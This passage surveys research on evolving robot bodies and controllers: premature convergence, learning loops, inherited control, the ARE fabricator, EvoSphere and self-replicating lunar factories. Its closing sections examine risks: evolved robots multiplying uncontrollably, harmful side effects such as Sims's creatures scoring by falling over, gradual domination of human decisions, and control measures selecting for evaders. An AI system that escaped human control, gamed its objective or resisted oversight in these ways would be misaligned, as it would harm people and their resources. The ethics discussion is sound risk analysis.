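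The search could not have produced Yu and colleagues' quadruped. When they compressed it with the network and then reconstructed it, the result had an extra module in its spine, front legs too far back and only one hind leg. They could find no set of eight numbers that yielded the original. Yet searching the compressed encoding led to better designs than searching the raw descriptions. An encoding can thus improve a search on average while excluding a good body that a person would think of at once.

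### Why good bodies disappear early

Sims's method and most of its successors evolve body and controller together, and they tend to settle on a body too soon. The shape hardly changes after a small part of the run, and the remaining generations refine the controller. Researchers call this *premature convergence*.

The usual explanation for why evolution discards better bodies is that they inherit controllers adapted to old ones. Suppose a robot walks 10 metres in a trial. A mutation lengthens its offspring's hind legs, and with a suitable gait the new body could walk 14 metres. But the offspring inherits a controller suited to short hind legs, so it stumbles and walks only 6 metres. The algorithm discards the better body because it scored lower. This problem gets worse the longer the parent's controller has adapted to the parent's body.

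Checking the explanation requires knowing how well the discarded bodies could have performed. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, estimated this for every body in a small design space. They used simulated soft robots on a grid of three by three cells, each empty or filled with one of four materials, two of which expand and contract on command. With at least three active cells required, this allows 1,305,840 bodies. They trained a neural controller for each body over 300 generations and used the best score as the estimate. A robot that never moves scores about −5, and one that just reaches the end of the course in time scores about 1.

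Mertan and Cheney then ran three algorithms that evolve body and controller together, each with some protection against premature convergence. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 10,000 generations and raised a body's estimated score whenever these longer runs found a better controller for it. The highest score rose to 5.87. They called a result near-optimal if it fell in the top 30% of the range of scores, which only 308 bodies could achieve.

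| Algorithm | Protection | Runs with a near-optimal result | Runs that ended next to a better body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | Newcomers lose only to designs that score higher after less optimisation | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | Keeps the best robot for each combination of active and passive cells | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Morphological innovation protection | Eases selection on robots with newly changed bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

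The last column is the most informative because, in these runs, changing a single cell would have produced a body with higher potential, and the algorithm had thousands of generations to make that change.

Two further comparisons suggest that the mismatch was the cause. A body mutation lowered the score during evolution much more than it lowered the estimated potential. Good bodies were also easy enough to find when the scores were right. When Mertan and Cheney gave an algorithm the true potentials and let it evolve bodies alone, it consistently found near-optimal ones with half the population and a tenth of the generations.

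Mertan and Cheney found that good bodies differ in how fast their controllers improve. Among the top bodies, the ranking early in training had almost no relation to the final ranking. Early selection among them is therefore close to random, and whichever body gets ahead accumulates controller training that later rivals lack. The researchers compare this to the advantage of the first company to enter a market.

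The title's "consistently" describes the selection errors better than the outcomes, since about one run in six ended near the optimum. The estimates are lower bounds, and they are least reliable for ranking the very best bodies. A flat, nine-cell world is very different from a walking machine, and changing one cell in nine is a drastic mutation, though earlier studies found that small changes also badly impair larger simulated robots. The version of innovation protection differed somewhat from the original, which may explain its low count. These limitations give little reason to doubt the mechanism, which had been the leading suspected cause for about a decade.

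### A learning loop inside the evolutionary loop

The main remedy is to give each new robot time to learn before measuring its fitness. An outer loop evolves bodies. For each body, an inner loop tries controllers, using reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation or another method, and the best controller's score becomes the body's fitness. In the example above, the robot with longer hind legs would have time to find its 14-metre gait.

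The measured benefit of adding learning to evolution depends on whether runs are compared by generations or by trials. *Generational Replacement and Learning* compared evolution with and without a learning loop of 30 trials per body, in simulated modular robots that had to travel as far as possible over rough ground. When the best robots survived from one generation to the next, the average best score after 166 generations was 12.77 with learning and 8.81 without. But the learners had used 30 times as many trials. With equal numbers of trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

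The same experiment also tested a simpler alternative, in which bodies evolved without learning until generation 166 and each then received 500 trials of controller learning. This raised the best score from 8.81 to 11.10, closing more than half of the gap. Much of the bodies' apparent inferiority was therefore due to poor control. For simulated robots, where trials use the most resources, the case for a learning loop is weaker than it first appears. It is much stronger if each body has to be built, because it then makes sense to get as much as possible out of each one.

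Learning also changes which bodies evolve. In Luo, Stuurman and colleagues' *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), robots that evolved with a learning loop became more symmetrical and branched over the generations and had relatively more limbs. Without learning, branching and the relative number of limbs declined. One plausible reason is that several limbs help little until a controller coordinates them, so a robot that cannot practise does better with a simple body.

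A learning loop that stops too soon brings back a version of the original problem. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, describe each body by two numbers: its *true potential* A, the score it reaches after full training, and its learning speed α. They fit both to the body's learning curve with the formula

score after C rounds of training = A × tanh(αC / C*)

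where C* is the number of rounds that full training takes, 3,000 in their experiments. The function tanh climbs steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. Here are two invented bodies:

| Rounds of training | Fast learner (A = 6, α = 6) | Slow learner (A = 10, α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

Earlier studies commonly stopped training at 1,000 rounds, when a fast learner can still outperform a body with more potential. Stopping this early is a problem because fast learners do not tend to have higher potential. Among 250 high-performing bodies, Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between learning speed and potential. In their evolution experiments, training for 1,000 rounds or fewer significantly underestimated the bodies' potential and filled the population with fast learners.

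In 2021, Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford observed that evolving bodies became quicker to learn over the generations, which they called the *morphological Baldwin effect*. Many researchers took it as a general tendency of evolution. Song and colleagues argue that the effect results from cutting training short. In their own robots, learning speed rose steadily over the generations under short training and stayed level under full training. They also note that the learning curves in the 2021 study were still rising when training stopped. Their case is good but indirect, because they used soft robots on a flat grid and did not repeat the original experiment with jointed, three-dimensional bodies.

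Fully training every body takes a lot of computation, so one proposed method extends training only when necessary. Each generation trains for 500 rounds, and the program works out which robots would survive if selection took place at that point. If the survivors learn more than 10% faster than the population average, selection is probably favouring fast learning, and the whole population trains for another 100 rounds, up to a limit of 2,000. On three tasks (carrying a box, pushing a box and crossing a soft bridge), the method used 65% to 81% fewer rounds than full training and found bodies of comparable quality. These averages come from only five runs per task.

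The learning loop may have another drawback. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies in their map, whose best controllers had all emerged while body and controller evolved together. They then kept each body fixed and tried ten times to evolve an equally good controller from scratch. For two of the five, the results suggested that a match was very unlikely. The ancestors of the original controllers had steered a series of different bodies, which may have kept their evolution from stalling. Mertan and Cheney acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because they picked the five cases after 300 large runs. If the effect is real, training a controller from scratch for every body loses this benefit of joint evolution.

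### Passing learned control to offspring

Training from scratch also discards what the parents learned. Like the bent arm of von Neumann's machine, learned control is not normally passed on. Offspring inherit the settings their parents started with, which is called *Darwinian inheritance*. But an engineer can write the learned settings back into the genotype so that offspring start with them. This is called *Lamarckian inheritance*, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life.

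One obstacle is that parent and offspring may have different joints. de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, copied the settings of the joints that both bodies shared and gave random settings to new ones. Each robot had only 30 trials in which to learn. They compared three arrangements over 20 runs each, with two types of controller on four kinds of terrain:

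- no inheritance of learned control
- inheritance of all 30 of the parent's trials, with the parent's scores attached, as a rough guide to where good controllers lie
- inheritance of the parent's five best controllers, which the offspring tested on its own body before using its other 25 trials to search further

Retesting the parent's best controllers gave the best results almost everywhere. Without inheritance, the 30 trials did little better than picking the best of 30 random controllers. The gain from learning increased over the generations when robots inherited controllers, so a lineage accumulated more practice than any single robot had time for.

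Inheriting a controller helped only offspring that closely resembled their parents. Inheritance produced more improvements than starting without it when the offspring's body was one edit away from the parent's, but fewer when it was two edits away. This fits an objection from Song and colleagues, who prefer to train every body separately because an inherited controller gives a head start to bodies like those it has already controlled. Inheritance makes better use of a small learning budget, but it may bring back some of the bias that the learning loop was meant to remove.

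A new robot can also learn from robots other than its parent. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) let new robots start from the controllers of the best, the most similar or randomly chosen members of the previous generation. These robots clearly outperformed robots that learned from scratch with the same number of trials. Learning from several teachers gave steadier improvements than learning from one, but no method of choosing teachers was best overall.

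Several older computer models found that Lamarckian inheritance fails when the environment changes, as expected, because what the parent learned goes out of date. Recent robot experiments found the opposite. According to *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, the results differ because inheriting learned control does harm only when the old and new environments demand conflicting behaviour and the robot cannot tell which one it is in.

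Each simulated soft robot had 50 learning trials per lifetime, and each setting had 20 runs of 100 generations. In the first setting, the bumps in the ground changed between generations, slightly in some runs and heavily in others. Lamarckian inheritance outperformed Darwinian inheritance at every level of change, presumably because a gait that works on one bumpy surface works on most. In the second, the goal switched between left and right every generation. Darwinian inheritance did better here because Lamarckian offspring started with a gait already trained for the wrong direction. In the third, the goal still switched, but the controller had an extra input that indicated the direction. Lamarckian inheritance again did better, and over several generations the robots evolved controllers that could go either way.

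The learning method also mattered. Reinforcement learning, which refines what it starts with, did worst of all with Lamarckian inheritance when the robots had no direction sensor, and best of all when they had one. Bayesian optimisation explores more widely, so it recovered better from a bad start. The sensor made no difference under Darwinian inheritance, probably because one lifetime was too short to learn to use it. All of these changes required a different way of moving but not a different body. It remains unclear whether inherited control helps or hinders when the environment changes so much that the old body no longer works.

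## The case for robots that make more robots

Nearly all the evolved bodies described so far existed only in simulation, and the few that engineers built, such as the GOLEM machines, had no offspring. Gusz Eiben of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Emma Hart of Edinburgh Napier University and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory want physical robots to produce others that differ slightly from their parents, so that the designs improve. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, wants machines that copy themselves without variation in order to increase output. Because the aims differ, an argument for one plan often doesn't support the other.

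### Why evolve robots outside a computer

The practical argument for varied offspring starts with places that engineers know too little about. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) gives the example of a robot for monitoring a remote rainforest. It might need legs, wheels or both. A small, flexible robot could slip through gaps in the vegetation, while a heavy one could crush obstacles. The designers then have to find a controller for whichever body they choose. Conventional engineering works well in orderly, unchanging surroundings, but a rainforest is neither orderly nor unchanging. Yet natural evolution has filled rainforests with animals that can move through them.

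Eiben admits that the analogy with nature may sound like wishful thinking, since natural evolution had billions of years. He puts more weight on four decades of evolutionary computing, in which algorithms have found good solutions to problems that are noisy or have no mathematical model. These algorithms need only a score for each candidate, so people could evolve a rainforest robot by testing candidates in a rainforest.

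They could also simulate the forest, but a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. Selection exploits the omissions, as it did with the four-legged robot that walked three times as far in simulation as on the floor. The problem is worse for unexplored places, because programmers can't model ground that nobody has seen. In *We're teaching robots to evolve autonomously*, Hart imagines sending robots ahead to prepare another planet for human settlers. Winfield's example, in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution*, is on Earth. His project planned to finish with a trial in a mock nuclear environment.

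These examples call for two arrangements. For the rainforest, Eiben suggests building a mock-up, such as a garden, and supervising evolution there until a robot performs well. Evolution then stops and a factory makes copies of that robot. This is a *breeder scenario*, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. For another planet, he proposes a production facility that travels with the robots and keeps working without direct human oversight. Robots with unsuitable bodies would fail without anyone scoring them, and the rest would carry a program that makes them prefer mates that do their job well. This is closer to an *ecosystem scenario*, in which whatever copies itself best spreads without human selection, although the designers would still have decided what makes a good mate.

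The argument from unknown places supports only evolution at the destination, because engineers must already know roughly what is inside a damaged reactor to build a useful mock-up of it. A mock-up does address the other complaint about simulators, since its mud and friction are real whether or not anyone thought of them. Evolution at the destination would address both complaints, but it needs a robot factory that can run unattended on another planet. According to Research Outreach's *EvoSphere* (2022), unsupervised robots would also improve more slowly than ones selected by a breeder, but the breeder has to start again whenever the task or the surroundings change.

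### The Triangle of Life and EvoSphere

*The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013) sets out a three-stage life cycle for robots that reproduce, running from conception to conception. *EvoSphere*, Eiben's later design for a robot habitat, gives each stage its own place.

| Stage | What starts it | Place in EvoSphere | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphogenesis | Conception: a program mixes two parents' genotypes, mutates the result and orders a robot | Birth clinic | Machines build the body that the genotype specifies |
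| Infancy | Delivery: the body is complete | Nursery | The robot learns to control its body, then takes a test |
| Mature life | Fertility: the robot passes the test | Arena | The robot works, keeps learning and may become a parent |

A parent lives on after conceiving a child and may have more offspring, while each child starts a triangle of its own.

Infancy gives a robot time to fit its inherited controller to its new body, as the learning loops do in simulation. The test at the end of infancy keeps robots that perform poorly from using up materials on offspring. Designers choose the test's criterion, which could be speed, energy collected or the number of collisions. Robots that fail leave the system, and their parts go into new ones.

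Eiben considers a learning stage convenient in simulation but necessary for built robots, whose bodies take hours to make. He contrasts it with morphological innovation protection, one of the three algorithms Mertan and Cheney compare. Innovation protection shields new robots from the established population by letting them breed at once and preventing their removal. The Triangle of Life protects the population from untested genes, so a new robot may not breed until it has passed its test, and the system can remove it if it fails.

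The Triangle does not prescribe how reproduction works. Eiben and colleagues describe three methods for robots made of modules:

- **A birth clinic.** The parents transmit their combined genotype to a central facility, which assembles the child from spare modules.
- **Self-sacrifice.** One parent comes apart and the child takes over its modules. Two robots go in and two come out, so the population grows only if enough leftover modules accumulate.
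- **Eggs.** A stationary module collects genotypes from robots that come near. It picks two, combines and mutates them, and then recruits loose modules to build the result.

The European project SYMBRION (2008–2013) developed hardware for the methods of reproduction that need no clinic. Its modules were small robots that could drive around separately or dock to form a larger one. A seed module selected a body plan from a stored set and signalled for the next module, which docked and signalled for others. In one demonstration, five modules docked flat on the floor, and the assembled robot then stood up. Reproduction by eggs ran only in a simple simulator. Winfield, in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, calls this the "smart matter" approach and concedes that it had limited success. One reason he gives, in Robohub's *The Triangle of Life*, is that the modules were bulky and came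 in only three types, which limited the range of bodies that could evolve.

EvoSphere produces its robots in a "birth clinic." Eiben prefers a single production site both for practicality and for safety, because people can switch it off.

### What the Autonomous Robot Evolution project built

Physical robots first reproduced in a deliberately simple experiment. In *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017), Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues took two robots through one complete life cycle and combined their genotypes to produce a third. People assembled the robots by hand from printed and ready-made parts. The experiment demonstrated reproduction with inheritance but not evolution, because with only one offspring there was essentially no selection.

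The Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE) then tried to automate the cycle. It brought together the University of York, Edinburgh Napier University, the University of the West of England and the Vrije Universiteit. The University of York's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* page describes the intended breakthrough as a facility where a colony of robots reproduces and evolves in real time while performing tasks that users set.

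The hardest part was the birth clinic, because 3D printers cannot make good motors or circuit boards. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, therefore divided each robot into a printed plastic *skeleton*, whose shape evolves, and ready-made *organs*, whose number and positions evolve. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe the finished process:

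1. An evolutionary algorithm produces a body plan in simulation, specifying the skeleton's shape and the position of each organ.
2. A 3D printer makes the skeleton.
3. A robot arm clips a head organ, which contains a battery and a small computer, into the skeleton while it is still stuck to the printer's plate.
4. Using the head as a handle, the arm pulls the skeleton free and sets it on a stand.
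5. The arm clips wheels, joints, sensors or castors onto mounting points that the printer has formed in the plastic. It then draws a coiled headphone cable out of each powered organ and plugs it into the head.
6. The robot receives its controller wirelessly and is ready to run.

In the 2019 version of the machine, people still carried the skeleton to the assembly area and fitted the wheels. Hale, Angus and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution*, added joints, which made legs possible. By 2023 the machine could turn a digital design into a working robot without human help, except that people still made the organs. A retired robot's organs can go into another body.

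The plan's most original feature was its link to a simulated population. One set of robots would evolve in a simulator and another in the laboratory, both using the same kind of genotype. A physical robot could therefore have a child with a simulated one, and the child could be simulated, physical or both. The simulator could run hundreds of generations in the time it took to test one physical robot. A program called the Ecosystem Manager would move genotypes between the two populations and give more weight to results from physical robots. Mouret and his co-authors had used physical trials to estimate which simulated gaits to trust, but in the ARE plan physical robots would also pass on genes.

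By 2023 the parts of this plan were at very different stages:

| Part of the plan | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Birth clinic | Built, and running without human hands |
| Nursery | In 2021, Eiben knew of no working example |
| Physical and simulated robots breeding together | Still the project's ultimate goal, according to Angus and colleagues |
| Complete EvoSphere | A first prototype was under development in Amsterdam at the end of 2022 |

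Like the GOLEM machines of 2000, the robots that Hale and colleagues built in 2019 evolved in a simulator before they were fabricated. The simulation ran for 200 generations with a population of 20. A less ambitious system in Cambridge had already come closer to physical evolution. In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot arm to glue motorised and passive cubes into simple robots. They built and tested 100 robots in each evolutionary run, so the performance of real bodies determined the next designs. But these robots had no sensors, and an external computer drove them.

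Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022) reported that the Amsterdam group was working on the EvoSphere prototype. Earlier that year, Eiben told Research Outreach that a system in which people finished each robot by hand was two to four years away (2024 to 2026), and a hands-free one five to ten years away (2027 to 2032).

### What the fabricator revealed about simulation

Angus and colleagues present ARE as a source of lessons and warn others against copying it. Their main lesson is that every hardware decision changed which robots could evolve. The printer builds upwards from a flat plate, so each robot had a flat underside, although the underside is one of the most useful places to vary in a machine that drives over rough ground. The head's base was about 130 mm square and the plate 280 mm, which left 75 mm on each side for everything else. The designers also required a ring of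 plastic around the head to guarantee that organs had somewhere to attach. Many of the evolved robots were little more than that ring with organs on it.

Electricity imposed another limit that simulators usually ignore. In a two-joint leg, the outer joint draws its current through two cables in a row. Each cable has a resistance of about one ohm, so it loses one volt for every ampere it carries. The joint's electronics may fail if the total loss exceeds about two volts. Let I₁ and I₂ be the currents, in amperes, that the inner and outer joints draw. The first cable carries both currents and the second carries only I₂, which gives

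(I₁ + I₂) + I₂ ≤ 2, or I₁ + 2 × I₂ ≤ 2

The inner joint can draw 1 ampere if the outer one draws only 0.5, but they cannot both draw 1 ampere. The voltage loss grows roughly with the square of the number of joints. By the same arithmetic, a chain of ten joints at about the lowest setting, 0.33 amperes each, would lose 18 volts, so ARE could not build the snake-like robots that other researchers had evolved in simulation.

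The project tried two ways to keep evolution within these limits. When the program discarded designs that the fabricator could not build, whole lineages died out and the survivors became too similar. When it repaired the designs instead, a small mutation might have no effect or change the robot drastically, which made gradual improvement difficult.

One evolved robot had both wheels on the same side, yet it drove in a straight line because its castors caught in the gaps between the laboratory's floor tiles. Few programmers would have thought to simulate those gaps. Another robot pushed its way past obstacles with a wedge of plastic.

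All this supports Eiben's view that simulation leaves out things that matter. It gives much less support to the hope that physical evolution will find better bodies. The fabricator ruled out unrealistic designs that the simulator allowed, but it was limited to one printer, one battery and one type of cable. Evolution could exploit the physical floor, but it had few useful bodies to choose from. A better fabricator might change that, and lessons from this one could also help engineers write better simulators.

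### Using robots to test ideas about evolution

*Towards autonomous robot evolution*, by Eiben, Hart and colleagues, also proposes using evolving robots to study evolution itself and the way intelligence emerges in a body, whether or not the robots have a practical use. A laboratory can rerun the evolution of its robots under different conditions as often as its budget allows, while biologists can compare fossils but cannot rerun the history of vertebrates.

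Suppose a biologist suspects that backbones spread because they helped early swimmers reach food. She could build robot fish whose genotypes set the number of vertebrae in the tail, then breed from the best feeders in one tank and from randomly chosen parents in another. If the number of vertebrae rose repeatedly in the first tank but not in the second, that would support her idea. An equal rise in both tanks would need an explanation other than feeding.

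The biologist John Long pioneered research of this kind with swimming robots that had artificial vertebrae. Eiben says the project showed what robot evolution can offer basic science but also exposed its practical limits. Building each generation by hand took days to weeks, so Long could run only a few experiments of a few generations each. An automated birth clinic would help such research even if nobody ever sent an evolved robot into a rainforest.

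Robots have some advantages over living subjects because researchers can read out a robot's controller, record everything it does and change one feature while leaving the rest alone. Robots also have an advantage over simulated animals when the physics is difficult, as it is for a flexible tail pushing against water. When the physics is simple, simulation is probably better because it allows far more generations and repetitions. A physically realistic robot can still be biologically unrealistic. A robot fish, for example, does not grow, and its genotype is a short list of numbers. Eiben, Bredeche and their co-authors accept this, and say they are more interested in life as it could be than in life as it is.

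This research needs physical robots with heritable variation, but the robots do not have to reproduce by themselves; Long's team did the breeding. Of all the reasons for evolving physical robots, the scientific one therefore depends least on the outcome of the dispute over runaway populations.

The group's most recent statement is more ambitious. In *Robot Evolution* (2026), Eiben, Miras and Hart adopt the principle "If evolution can create intelligence, artificial evolution can create artificial intelligence". Natural history supports the claim that this is possible given enough time and material, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory could ever supply enough of either.

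### Exact copies for the Moon

Ellery wants a factory on the Moon that builds exact copies of itself. Ellery and Eiben argue for avoiding variation there, both because unwanted changes are dangerous and because variation wastes material. An evolving population leaves behind failed designs, which a lunar industry would have to collect and recycle.

NASA studied a similar factory in 1980. Eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers spent that summer considering what automation could do for space missions over the next 25 to 50 years (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*). They examined four candidate missions, including an Earth-observing system and an autonomous explorer. The boldest was a self-replicating lunar factory. The proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), base the case for industry beyond Earth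 on rising energy costs and the depletion of good ores.

The chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes an automated plant that people would control remotely and could reprogram to make many products. The plant would also build copies of itself, which could build further copies. The copies did not have to be identical, since engineers on Earth could improve or enlarge later factories as needs changed. Any changes would therefore come from redesign, not from mutation and selection. Another NASA report from 1980, *Self-replicating systems*, laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration, but NASA never built the factory.

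Ellery's version depends on 3D printing. A digger, a lathe and a printer all consist of structural parts, motors and control electronics. The structural parts are the easiest to print. In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery argues that if a printer could also make motors and electronics from lunar materials, it could make any of these machines, including another printer. Such a printer would do the job of the constructor in von Neumann's scheme.

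Ellery chose vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, for the electronics because they need only a few materials, most of which the Moon can supply. But even a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates, so an ordinary computer made of these bulky tubes would be enormous. Ellery's machines would instead have small neural networks wired directly into their circuits, with weights fixed in advance. His group has built a two-neuron circuit that steers a desktop robot around obstacles. As of 2019, the printed motor was nearly complete, but the group had not yet printed a working vacuum tube.

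The purpose of sending robots that make more robots is to avoid launch costs. Ellery (2016), in *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, assumes that it costs $2 million to land one kilogram on the Moon, so a one-tonne "seed" factory would cost $2 billion to deliver. If the seed led to 1,000 factories, which he expects in under seven generations, the delivery cost would be $2 million per factory. The machines would then stop copying themselves and start making other products. Cheaper rockets weaken this argument because they also reduce the cost of sending finished machines, but that cost still rises with every machine sent, while the cost of delivering a seed is paid once.

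### The growth formula

The argument depends on exponential growth. Let r be the number of offspring that each machine builds in one generation. The parents keep working, so every machine present at the start of a generation has become 1 + r machines by the end. Starting from one seed, the population after m generations is

P = (1 + r)^m

Ellery and Eiben use r = 2 and m = 13, which gives 3^13 = 1,594,323 machines. The formula in their paper is slightly different. It adds up the populations of all thirteen generations:

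3 + 9 + 27 + … + 1,594,323 = 2,391,483

That total overstates the number of machines in existence because it counts the same machines repeatedly. The seed is present in every generation, so the sum includes it thirteen times. The error does not affect the argument, since the total and the correct count both round to the figure of about 2 million that Ellery and Eiben give. *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread through the Solar System* (Ellery, 2021) uses a single power and correctly gives more than 1.5 million.

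The table compares the replicators with a conventional factory that also builds two machines in each period, but whose products cannot build anything.

| Generation or period | Replicators in existence | Running total in the printed formula | Conventional factory and its products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 | 7 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 3,279 | 15 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,572 | 21 |
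| 13 | 1,594,323 | 2,391,483 | 27 |

To match the replicators by period 13, the conventional factory would have to build about 122,640 machines in every period from the start. EvoSphere's birth clinic belongs in the last column because, although its robots vary, their number can rise only as fast as one clinic can build them.

In the 2021 version of the argument, the seed weighs ten tonnes and costs $7.5 billion to launch. Divided among 1,594,323 machines, that comes to about $4,700 each. Launching them all from Earth at the same price each would cost about $12 quadrillion, roughly a century of the world's economic output. But the $4,700 covers only the launch, not the cost of developing a machine that can copy itself, which is far harder to design than a factory that makes one product, or the cost of any supplies it still needs from Earth.

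The result is also very sensitive to r. If each machine produced an average of 1.5 offspring per generation instead of two, the population after thirteen generations would be about 149,000. With one offspring each, it would be 8,192, or half of one per cent of the original figure. Breakdowns and shortages would lower the average. The formula also measures time in generations, so thirteen generations could take about one year if a copy takes a month to build, or 65 years if it takes five years.

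## The case against self-reproducing robot populations

*Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (Eiben, Ellers et al., 2021) identifies multiplication, maladaptation and domination as risks of robot evolution. Its lead author, Gusz Eiben, wants robots to breed in the physical world. He and his colleagues, who work in ecology, philosophy, law and computer science, published early because they expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve with little human help within a decade. They thought it would probably be too late to wait for the problems to appear.

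### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

The *multiplication risk* is that robots evolve to reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, at least locally. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues compare this to a plague of locusts, which can strip the crops from a large area and cause a famine even though a single locust does little harm. Exact replicators could also become too numerous, but they keep copying at roughly the rate their designers set. When copies vary and no human chooses the parents, selection pushes the rate up. Suppose 99 robots each build one offspring per generation, while a single mutant and all its descendants build two. If supplies last, the mutant's line outnumbers all the others by generation 12.

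The *maladaptation risk* arises because selection for a task favours whatever gets the task done, regardless of side effects. Robots that need building material might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the worst case, they might injure people who get in their way. In a harmless example of the same mechanism, Karl Sims's virtual creatures could earn a walking score by falling over. Sims could change his rule and start again, which is harder to do when robots are already outdoors and have offspring.

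The *domination risk* is that robots gradually take over decisions that people used to make, because they have become cleverer, stronger or emotionally steadier than people, even though nobody selected them to take over. The robots might be benevolent, like parents who decide how far from home a child may play, but people would still lose some autonomy. As an argument against evolving robots in particular, this is much weaker than the other two, because it requires abilities far beyond those of any robot evolved so far, and a conventionally designed robot with those abilities would raise the same worry.

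Eiben, Ellers and colleagues argue that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm through multiplication and maladaptation, because robots have bodies and because individually weak robots could achieve a lot together, as ants and wasps do. They contrast these concerns with the fear of superintelligence, which many people in 2021 considered implausible or remote. Locusts do show that animals with very small brains can ruin harvests. But locusts also use the leaves they eat to produce offspring, and no robot can do anything comparable. Even if dangerous robots needed little intelligence, they would still need the ability to feed and reproduce.

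### Designing the process instead of the robot

Engineers normally design a robot directly. They can instead design an evolutionary system that produces the robots, an approach Eiben, Ellers and colleagues call *second-order engineering*. The lamp robot is a small example, since nobody specified its crossed wiring.

Evolution makes a robot population harder to predict for two reasons. First, it produces many failures for each success, so a physical population would contain many largely arbitrary machines, some of which might do damage before selection removed them. Second, its larger innovations tend to come from putting an existing feature to a new use. An arm that evolved to push branches aside might, after a small change in the controller, start pulling batteries out of other robots. An inspector would have had no reason to reject the first robot with such an arm. A safety assessment therefore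 has to cover possible later generations as well as existing robots.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) had been less worried about evolution within a fixed design space. They discuss an attempt to evolve a robot's controller together with a few properties of its body, such as its size and the number and position of its sensors. They note that evolution could vary only what the designer had foreseen, and they count this in favour of safety. They are right about bodies, since an encoding that cannot describe a gripper will never produce one. But the encoding does not limit behaviour in the same way. Gaps between floor tiles kept one of ARE's robots driving straight, though nothing in ARE's encoding referred to them.

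If nobody can predict the robots, it is also unclear who should answer for them. Suppose a robot of the fortieth generation digs up a water main. One team wrote the mutation rules, a client set the task and an operator ran the birth clinic, but none of them chose the digging arm or knew it would appear. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, meaning that someone ought to take responsibility for a serious risk but it is not obvious who. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues stress that the gap concerns the future as well as blame for the past, because somebody must be responsible for watching the population and taking precautions.

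Eiben, Ellers and colleagues apply an account of human control by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system must behave in line with human interests, and at least one person must understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think that monitoring and controlling reproduction could do much to meet the first condition, but they concede that nobody yet understands such an evolutionary process well enough to meet the second. A program can at least log every genotype and the whole family tree, and check a new genotype before anyone builds the robot.

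Such records would show which mutation produced the digging arm, but not whether anyone should have foreseen it. Many countries already deal with a similar problem in law by making the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not careless. A rule like that would settle who pays for the water main, but it would not give anyone the understanding needed to prevent the next accident.

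Second-order engineering also has precedents. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without designing them, and engineers who train a neural network do not choose its weights. But farmers decide which animals mate, and a trained network has no offspring, so the objection is strongest against an ecosystem scenario.

### Runaway replicators, from Dyson to Joy

The fear of machines that multiply out of control is older than the research on evolving them. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined an "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities or raise chickens. Dyson assumed people would always control its programs, but he still warned that unwise use could lead rapidly to ecological disaster.

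The best-known warning is in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler about *assemblers*, microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Drexler added that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. The threat he described became known as the "grey goo" problem.

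Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the argument to robots in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He wrote that a bomb goes off only once, whereas one self-copying machine can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would require neither, so that knowledge alone would enable a small group to cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and considered it "only a small step" from such a robot to a species of robots that made evolved copies of themselves.

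Joy distrusted technical defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He also pointed to antibiotic-resistant bacteria and DDT-resistant mosquitoes. In both cases the control measure selected for the individuals it failed to kill. The same could happen in any robot population with heritable variation.

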